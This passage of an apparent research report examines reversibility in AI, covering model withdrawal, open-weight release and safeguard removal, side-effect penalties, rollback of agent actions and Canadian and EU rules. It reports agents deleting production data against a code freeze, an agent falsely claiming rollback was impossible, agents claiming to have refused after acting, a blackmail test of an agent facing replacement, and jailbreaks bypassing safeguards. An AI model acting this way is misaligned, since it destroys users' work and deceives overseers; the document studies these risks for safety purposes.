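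Finally, users' dependence on a model can delay its withdrawal. After the protests over GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI waited to retire the model until nearly everyone had moved to newer ones. It gave about two weeks' notice of the final retirement and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though at ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. A slow retirement is kinder to users, but a developer that discovers a serious danger in a model cannot wait six months for them to switch.

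### The argument against open release

In "Beyond the Binary", Özcan and colleagues do not oppose open release in general, but they want developers to show that a powerful model is safe enough before they publish it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall the copies of a published model.
2. People who hold a copy can remove its safeguards.
3. Some of its dangers may come to light only after publication.
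4. Developers should therefore have to demonstrate safety first, and the more capable the model, the stronger the evidence should be.

Defenders of open weights mostly accept that a release cannot be undone, but they dispute that permanence is only a drawback. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing project Drupal, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost the model on a Friday evening because of an order that had nothing to do with the company. No government or supplier could have done this to a company running its own copy of an open model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. They can use it without a provider's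 permission, even if the provider no longer exists.

However, permanence preserves faulty models as well as good ones. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who missed it in 2026 could have kept it. But if OpenAI had published the April 2025 version, which encouraged self-harm, that version would still be in circulation. The value of permanence therefore depends on the model. A cassava model could do little damage even if misused, so permanence greatly benefits its users at almost no risk to the public.

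Many people on both sides accept this distinction. In 2026, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, after reports that American officials might restrict the use of Chinese models. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The remaining dispute is mainly about which models count as dangerous and who has to prove it.

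There is strong evidence that users can remove a released model's safeguards. Thousands of altered models without their original safeguards are available online, and Casper and colleagues report that even safeguards designed to resist tampering have been removed with modest effort. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better in some fields, such as biology, because the model never learns the information. But this protection is also limited, since a user can supply the missing information from a textbook.

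Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The developer of a hosted model can improve its safeguards for every user at once, as Anthropic did when it updated Fable 5's filter in June. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one. Hosted models are not secure either, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Their safeguards can still be much harder to bypass. In simulated tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards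 between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The testers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an independent repetition would carry more weight.

Buytaert argues instead that much of the protection belongs outside the model. Whoever builds a product decides which data the model can reach and which of its actions need a person's approval. A publisher, for example, can prevent its AI system from deleting articles even if the model proposes it. This is a sensible way to protect honest users from a model's mistakes, but it doesn't stop an attacker who builds the whole system himself.

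The weights of GLM-5.3 were already public when the research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model could exploit the delay between the publication of a software fix and its arrival on users' computers. A fix shows where the weakness is, and Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the model could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. This was not a complete surprise, because Z.ai had advertised the model's skill in cybersecurity. But even people who now think the weights should have stayed private cannot withdraw them.

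One objection to withholding a model's weights is that publishing them helps people find dangers sooner. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly without a provider's permission, and Casper and colleagues credit the publication of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. This benefit is real, and it extends to later models with the same faults. It is a weaker reason to publish a model that might itself be very dangerous, because researchers would discover the danger after it was too late to withhold the model. Giving selected researchers early access to the weights would preserve some of the benefit, although each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak.

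Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow for every model, because publishing one more may add little risk if people can already get equally capable models. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

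OpenAI used a similar comparison when it decided to publish gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues object that this makes the standard "a moving target". Suppose each new model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack by 2 percentage points over the best model already public. No single release looks important, but after ten of them the chance has risen by 20 points. A developer could measure the total increase by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI. That would not make the developer responsible for the whole increase, or make its own restraint any more effective.

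The two positions differ most when the evidence is unclear. Under the rule in "Beyond the Binary", a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous keeps the weights private, while under Buytaert's test it may publish them. Reversibility favours the first rule, because a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall published ones. How much this advantage matters depends on how soon somebody else would publish an equally capable model.

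### How long withholding helps

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

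Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined two older open models. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

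| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI's own results suggest that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI used different tests and models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because some developers prepare their models for the public tests, in which case the usual figures understate the lag. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

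A company that keeps a leading model's weights private can therefore expect to delay the spread of the model's abilities by months. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview fits this estimate. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 gave the public similarly strong attack capabilities about five months after Anthropic announced its model. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models left little point in debating access to the closed one.

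A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. Suppose a closed model finds 1,000 flaws in the software that hospitals use, and the manufacturer can fix 200 a month. If an equally capable open model arrives after five months, all the flaws will have been fixed, but if it arrives after three, 400 will remain. AISI therefore warns that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, as summarised in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Hospitals also remain exposed until they install the updates, particularly if attackers can use a model to work out the flaws from the fixes.

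A developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights needs to know how soon another company would publish an equally good model, and the lag between open and closed models doesn't measure that. When Raschka made his comparison, 29 days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, no other open-weight model had caught up. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, it would have delayed the public availability of a model at that level by at least that long, and by longer if its nearest rivals had also held back.

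## Whether an AI agent's actions can be undone

When a provider switches off a hosted model, every agent running on it stops, but the files those agents deleted stay deleted. People who give an agent access to files, accounts or customers therefore need to know which of its individual actions they could reverse.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of reversibility from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. An action is reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the previous state. Moving a file to another folder is reversible in this sense, but shredding the only copy of a letter is not.

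### A penalty for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) expressed this idea as a number in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it gains nothing by avoiding a vase in its way. They wanted a general penalty for side effects, so that designers would not have to list everything the robot might break.

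They begin with the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the highest expected value of *γ*ᴺ that the agent can achieve

Here *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 1, reachability is the agent's best chance of ever getting to *y*. If *γ* is smaller, a slow return counts for less than a quick one. The relative reachability penalty then compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

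*d* = the average, over all states *s*, of max(0, *R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*))

Suppose the robot can stand at either end of the room, A or B, and the vase is either whole or broken, which gives four states. Starting at A with the vase whole, the robot can reach all four, because it can still break the vase. Starting at B with the vase broken, it can reach only the two states in which the vase is broken. With *γ* set to 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the penalty for walking around it is 0.

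The agent maximises its reward minus *β* × *d*, where the designer chooses *β*. If reaching B earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1, the two-step direct path scores 8 and the four-step detour scores 6, so without a penalty the robot takes the direct path and breaks the vase. If *β* is 10 and the designer applies the penalty once, the direct path scores 8 − 5 = 3, and the robot takes the detour. A robot that has to make an omelette will still break eggs if the reward is large enough, whereas a flat ban on irreversible actions would stop it from cooking.

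A simpler penalty would measure only whether the agent can return to the baseline, but it would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. The relative reachability penalty rises from 0.5 for one vase to 0.75 for two. But each further vase adds only half as much as the one before, so the penalty barely discourages a robot that has broken ten vases from breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people.

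### Choosing the baseline

An agent penalized for irreversible changes can do harm to avoid the penalty if those changes are measured against a poor baseline. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry diner. When the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible loss, so the agent takes the plate off the belt.

In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the agent takes the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which brings the world closer to the baseline.

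Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives, as long as the designer also simulates delayed effects. But it excuses some careless behaviour. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had proposed this step-by-step baseline, together with a penalty based on goals instead of states. *Q*ᵢ(*a*) measures how well the agent could still achieve goal *i* after action *a*, and the penalty adds up the changes:

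penalty(*a*) = |*Q*₁(*a*) − *Q*₁(nothing)| + |*Q*₂(*a*) − *Q*₂(nothing)| + …

If breaking the vase lowers the attainable value of "display the vase" from 10 to 0 and of "keep the floor clean" from 5 to 4, the penalty is 11, the sum of the two losses. The designer does not need to know which goals people care about. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

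The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the value an agent can attain. Suppose an agent is about to be shut down, which would reduce the value it can attain to 0, and it could disable its off switch and attain 5. A penalty on losses alone would permit this, but Turner and colleagues' version imposes a penalty of 5. However, it also penalizes useful changes that give the agent new abilities.

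Neither penalty came into general use. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible outside very small worlds. Turner continued the work on attainable goals in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable-goals penalty to language-model agents by replacing the goals with scores from several weaker overseers. But researchers who study side effects in language-model agents have mostly tested finished models for risky actions, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) recounts.

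### Deleting a file, sending an email and moving money

Whether a current AI agent's actions can be undone depends mostly on the software around it. That software can save a snapshot (a copy of a system's state) and roll the system back to it. It can also delay an action or prompt a person to approve it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have permission to write it back, and the change must not have been seen, received or acted on by anyone outside. A backup meets only the first requirement.

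| Action | What the owner of the system can restore | What rollback can't reach | Useful precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | The file, from a backup | Decisions people made while it was missing | A snapshot before the deletion |
| Sending an email | The sender's mailbox | What the recipient has read, copied or forwarded | A delay before sending |
| Moving money | The sender's own records | Money in someone else's account | A spending limit, or approval beforehand |

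Rollback restores a system to a saved state, so it can undo changes only within that system. Restoring a sender's mailbox doesn't make the recipient forget an email. A company that pays the wrong supplier can correct its own accounts in seconds, but it needs the cooperation of the supplier, a bank or a court to get the money back.

Rollback can add to the harm. If a company restores its records to a point before a payment, an agent that reads them will find the bill unpaid and may pay it again. The same confusion arises when a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this second case with two small open-weight models. The agents completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they correctly completed only 47% of the tasks they had shown they could do.

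Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53% of trials, and in 35% of those with a wire transfer. Attaching a unique key to each payment let the receiving server recognise and ignore repeated requests. This eliminated duplicate wire transfers, but only because the server supported such keys. Six of the twelve services in the test had no protection against duplicates.

Even within a single system, rollback can destroy later work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file to undo an agent's edit, after a colleague had edited another paragraph, the colleague's work disappeared in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to decide.

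In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added later. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, which is all the planning definition of reversibility requires. Anyone testing a rollback should therefore also check whether later work has survived.

A delay lets the user cancel an action before it happens, so nothing has to be undone. An email program that waits 30 seconds before sending a message lets the user cancel it, but only if the user notices the mistake in that time. An agent working overnight would need a much longer delay.

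### A deleted production database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build programs by describing them. The agent deleted a live database of business contacts even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had wrongly reported that rollback was impossible.

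Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that the data was restored from a snapshot the platform had kept, and concludes that "the boundary that mattered was reversibility", not the instruction the agent had received. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate test data from live data automatically, improved its rollback and added a mode that lets the agent plan but not act.

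A snapshot protects data only if the agent can't delete the snapshot too. In July 2026 several programmers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted data while they were using it through Codex, the company's coding tool. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) lists the cases, including one in which the agent deleted nearly every file on an entrepreneur's Mac and another in which it deleted a different developer's production database. In every reported case, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps an agent away from the rest of the computer. According to nocode.tech's *Vibe Coding*, OpenAI's head of Codex acknowledged that the deletions happened under those settings.

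### Halting an agent

A halt order limits further damage. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of such an order, which is good evidence that the company can meet the stopping condition for jobs on its own computers. But an agent that sends two messages a second could send another 70 in that time, and halting the agent would not recall any of them.

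Stopping can also leave a task half done. If an agent moving customer records between databases deletes each record from the old database before writing it to the new one, a halt between the two steps loses the record. Sah and colleagues found that simple retries, unique keys and a log kept by the agent's software all failed on the multi-part tasks they tested when a fault occurred partway through. A halt is therefore safer if the tools can complete or cancel a change as a whole.

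### Less autonomy for less reversible actions

Ghanem proposes five criteria for how much an agent may do alone: how bad a mistake would be, how easily someone could undo it, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the agent. He considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". The table simplifies his rule, which he wrote for software security. A fifth level, L0, leaves the work to a person.

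| Level | What the agent may do | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Act, with people informed later or not at all | Undoing is automatic and fast, harm would be small, a good independent check exists, and attackers have little influence | Sorting security alerts |
| L3 | Act within limits that a person set in advance | There is no time for review, and the action is reversible or easy to check | Blocking a source of traffic until the block expires |
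| L2 | Act once a person approves | A mistake would be grave or hard to undo, and there is time for review | Changing code that controls who can log in |
| L1 | Give advice | No good check exists, and a mistake would be grave or an attacker could interfere | Explaining odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

The same action can move between levels. An agent may disconnect a live server without approval only if automatic restoration is in place and has been tested. Companies can therefore give agents more freedom by investing in rollback, much as the government in the worked example on option value could pay to make withdrawal cheaper.

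Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They let an agent act alone when the action has no effect, but it must report afterwards if it changes something it can restore exactly. If it can only compensate for the change, it needs approval or a budget agreed in advance. If recovery would be hard, it must ask permission each time, and it may never take an irreversible action on its own.

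Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, would give AI systems no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse. The argument for this strictness is that rare errors add up. If each action has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one loss in 100,000 actions is about 63%. The formula treats all losses alike, though, and a company may reasonably accept that risk when the loss is minor, such as an embarrassing email.

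Approval also takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a crude rule that asked before every change, so sorting actions by reversibility saved no effort. In runs where an attack had succeeded, their system would have asked for approval before all 29 of the harmful actions the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for the crude rule. The whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks of data. A replay also can't show whether people would have refused the requests. Ghanem warns that people who approve too many requests stop checking them, which is a reason to ask only about the few actions that can do lasting harm.

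Kang and colleagues instead use software called POLAR to block actions. It looks for a sequence of steps that would undo what the agent proposes, scores each step between 0 and 1, and uses the lowest score. If an agent proposes changing a booking, which scores 0.9, and notifying an outside company, which scores 0, the plan scores 0. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.8. In simulated customer service, it improved task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and field. Weaker models handling airline bookings gained most, while stronger models often did worse. The task scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the blocking prevented.

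### Can models recognise an irreversible action?

Many tests of AI agents don't measure whether the agents' actions can be undone. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that the benchmarks it examined count an irreversible payment, deletion or message as correct if it completes the task.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether models recognise actions that can't be undone, using cases in which reading something removes an option. In a hypothetical example, a shop will exchange a gift card only if nobody has revealed its code, so an agent that looks at the code to be thorough can no longer exchange the card. This is an unusual kind of action, and a model that fails the test might still recognise the danger in a command that plainly deletes something.

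Agents can also recognise the problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and afterwards claim to have refused. A supervisor who read only the final message would think the agent had not acted.

OpenAI measures whether its coding models avoid destructive actions. The scores, as reproduced by OwnYourAI, rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Despite this improvement, the later GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files in July 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. Tenten, a software vendor, cites OpenAI figures showing that unintended behaviour of all kinds when the models operate a computer fell from 22.0% to 2.4%.

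People find the classification difficult too. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, and Sufi later reviewed a sample with an AI's help. Of 148 new ratings, 75 matched the original label and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether an automatic notification to an outsider makes an otherwise reversible change irreversible. A model's score on such a test depends partly on what the test's designers decided to count.

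### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic argues that humanity has to avoid irrecoverable mistakes in the transition to advanced AI, but doesn't have to get everything right. It applies the same idea to everyday tasks, asking Claude to weigh how reversible a harm is, among other factors. It also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can take a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible.

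Anthropic also wants Claude to raise doubts before it starts a task, as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. This is sensible for tasks like transferring customer records, where stopping partway is worse than finishing or never starting.

Written guidance can influence what a model does. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write its own training exercises from guidelines partly adapted from Anthropic's constitution. After training, its rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8% on a test in which an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail or worse. The test covers unethical actions in general, so the result is only indirect evidence that a model will pause before deleting a database.

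OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

### When waiting is irreversible too

Advice to prefer caution assumes that doing nothing is safe. Suppose an agent looks after a hospital's computers at night and sees signs on a server of ransomware, software that makes files unreadable so that criminals can demand payment. Wiping the server would stop an attack but destroy the 100 patient records entered since the last hourly backup. An administrator could respond in twenty minutes, but a real attack would destroy 10,000 records by then.

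The agent should disconnect the server if it can, because someone can reconnect it later. If it can't, both remaining choices may cause permanent loss. Wiping destroys 100 records for certain, while the expected loss from waiting is 10,000 records multiplied by the probability that the attack is real. Wiping is therefore better whenever that probability is above 1%.

Shu and Wei's rule would forbid the agent to wipe the server if doing so counts as a decision that is very costly to reverse. Ghanem's framework supports two answers. He says the limits for urgent, unsupervised action cover only reversible actions, and that the machine may not take any other action that can't wait for approval. But his table of conditions also allows L3 for irreversible actions when a good independent check exists. Under that version, the agent could wipe the server once a separate detection tool had confirmed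 the attack.

The stricter rule protects better against deception. If criminals learn that the agent wipes servers on suspicion, they can destroy records by faking the signs of an attack. If only one alarm in 200 is real, waiting loses 50 records on average and wiping loses 100, so the agent should wait. A cautious default therefore suits an agent that can't tell real emergencies from false ones, but it can be disastrous if the agent can tell them apart.

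The hospital's managers can settle much of this in advance. They can authorise the agent to wipe a server if two independent detectors agree, so that people still make the decision but nobody has to answer a call within minutes. They can also back up the records every five minutes instead of every hour, so that wiping the server would lose about 8 records instead of 100.

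## Reversibility in the rules that govern AI

A hospital's managers can decide in advance what their own AI agent may do because they know their servers and backups. Governments have to write rules for systems they have never seen, and other people decide whether the effects of those systems count as reversible. Canada has had such a rule for its federal departments since 2019, and the European Union included several in its AI Act of 2024. UNESCO issued a recommendation to its member states in 2021.

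### Canada's four impact levels

Canadian federal departments use software to make or support decisions on matters such as benefits, permits and immigration. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires them to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using such a system on real cases. The assessment is an online questionnaire that scores the department's answers and assigns the project to one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels.

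The 2023 version of the directive described each level partly by how reversible its effects would be. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendment, in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), reworded the levels but kept their order. The last two columns of the table also follow the draft.

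| Level | Effects in the 2023 directive | Effects in the 2024 draft | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Little to no, easily reversible and brief | The system | An assistant deputy minister |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system | An assistant deputy minister |
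| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | High, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing | Only a person | The head of the department |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Only a person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2023 directive described reversibility as "often" going with a level, while the draft made it part of the level's description. Both versions assume that larger effects last longer and are harder to reverse, so decisions that break this pattern fit no row of the table. If a department wrongly stops paying someone's only income, the effect is grave, but an official who notices the same day can restore the payment. Wrongly refusing a permit to film a one-day event in a national park has a small effect that nobody can reverse once the day has passed.

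In practice departments do not choose a level by reading these descriptions. The number of points decides.

### What the answer on reversibility is worth

The current guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A project that scores up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV.

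Reversibility is one of 20 questions about impact, which together are worth at most 52 points. A project with the maximum for impact and no points in any other area would score

52 / 169 = 31%

This is only Level II, "moderate impact", even though the department would have rated the effects as grave and as permanent as the form allows. A real project would also score points in other areas, but it would need about 35 more to reach Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than those about impact.

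The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four possible answers to the question on reversibility: reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat assigns more points to questions it considers more important. In one published assessment, "reversible" scored 1 point. If each worse answer adds another point, "irreversible" would score 4, a difference of 3 points, or 1.8% of the maximum. The answer could then change a project's level only if the project was already very close to a boundary.

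Other parts of the scoring can easily outweigh reversibility. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, such as consulting experts and protecting privacy, may deduct 15% from a project's risk score. Suppose a project has 95 points, including those for an irreversible effect. That is 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers the score to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. The system may then make the decision without a person, although its effects are just as irreversible.

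Under the Canadian rule, a department that does not know the answer to a question has to select the lowest-scoring option, which for this question is "reversible". The Telstra test, by contrast, shifts the burden of proof to the developer once a serious threat is plausible. The Canadian rule may be reasonable for minor facts about a project, but it suits reversibility poorly, since not knowing how to undo an effect is itself a reason for caution. Adding a fifth answer, "unknown", with the same points as "difficult to reverse", would remove the problem.

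The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, now puts less emphasis on reversibility. An earlier edition said that reversibility and duration distinguish the impact levels. The current edition says that the levels "also vary" with reversibility and duration, as well as with the system's context and data, which describes the scoring more accurately.

### An assessment of employment insurance claims

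The assessment that gave 1 point for "reversible" concerns a system for employment insurance. Officials have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a past claim. They have received about 300,000 of these tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Officials can then concentrate on the claims that are likely to change, and the programme can close the others.

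The department rated the effects as reversible and brief. The project scored 30 out of 126 points (24%) on the scale used at the time, which put it in Level I.

In the worst case the department describes, a claimant should receive more money but the model marks the claim as unchanged. Officials can reverse this by reopening the claim, and they recalculate if a claimant asks. Staff also check a random sample of the claims the model marks as unchanged. "Reversible" is therefore a defensible answer. But claimants have to suspect a mistake before they ask, and at Level I the department did not have to tell them it was using a model. The department reports that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If this means that one closed claim in ten is wrong, closing 100,000 claims would produce 10,000 errors, and officials would find only those that came up in the sample or that a claimant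 asked about.

The form has a box for explaining the answers on reversibility and duration. The department filled it with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog that it used to answer several other questions. The paragraph doesn't mention how anyone would correct a mistake.

If "irreversible" was worth 4 points, that answer would have raised the project's total to 33, or 26%, and moved it from Level I to Level II. The two intermediate answers would probably have left it in Level I. At Level II, the 2023 directive would have required the department to have at least one qualified expert review the system, to publish the review or a summary of it, and to notify claimants in plain language.

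The 2024 draft would make decisions like these easier to undo in practice. It would require a public notice at every level, including Level I, and "timely, effective, and easy to access" ways to challenge a decision. Departments would also have to record complaints and the cases in which officials overrule the system, and use these records to correct problems. These duties would probably help claimants more than the new wording of the levels, because they would help people discover mistakes while there is still time to correct them.

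### Adding high-risk uses in the European Union

The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, rather than scoring individual projects. Companies that provide systems for these uses must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the list if it belongs to an area already covered, such as employment or education, and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed.

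Article 7 gives eleven criteria for judging this risk, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether those people can opt out. Point (i) concerns how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome with the technical means available. Like Bergen's definition, this criterion makes reversibility depend on what people can do.

However, point (i) ends with a proviso that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Only these harms can justify adding a use to the list, so the Commission can never treat such a harm as easily reversible, which is the finding most favourable to the provider.

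The proviso rules out only "easily" reversible, so the Commission can still use the criterion to distinguish between outcomes that are hard to reverse and those that are impossible to reverse. Suppose one AI system assigns pupils to reading groups and another decides which pupils repeat a year. A teacher can move a child to another reading group within a week, but a child who has wrongly repeated a year cannot get that year back. If both mistakes affect the right to education, neither counts as easily reversible, but the Commission could still treat the second as worse.

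It could also consider mistakes that people correct before any harm occurs. If the system wrongly recommends that a child repeat a year and the head teacher rejects the recommendation before anyone acts on it, the child has suffered no adverse impact, so the proviso does not apply. The Commission would then be assessing much the same thing as under point (d), which covers how independently the system acts and whether a person can override it.

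The proviso matters most when a company argues that its system is harmless because people can appeal. Suppose a system wrongly rejects a family's claim for housing benefit. The family wins its appeal after six months and receives the money, but has already lost its flat. Sunstein's doubt about whether outsiders can tell when a remedy is enough applies here, and the proviso prevents the company from claiming that the appeal undid the harm. Another criterion, on whether existing law offers effective redress, excludes claims for damages, much as Bergen ranked compensation last.

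The same eleven criteria apply when the Commission considers removing a use from the list, so a provider cannot get its product removed just by pointing to a good appeals procedure.

The proviso has the disadvantage of treating a small, quickly corrected harm like a lasting one. It also gives providers less credit for making mistakes easy to correct, although they may get some under the criteria on human override and the severity of the harm. Presuming that such harms are not easily reversible, but letting providers overturn that presumption with evidence, would keep most of the protection and reward better design. But the provider would usually have the best evidence, and the people harmed would find it difficult to challenge.

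### Stopping a system and reporting an incident

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with systems already in use. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. That person must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A safe state is especially important for agents, which may have to stop halfway through a task.

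People can reverse an AI system's output without reversing its effects. If a recruiter sees within an hour that a system has wrongly rejected an applicant, changing the output may be enough. After three weeks, the recruiter can still change the output, but the company may have given the job to someone else. Article 14 therefore supports the stopping condition within one organisation, but it supports the undoing condition only when people notice mistakes early.

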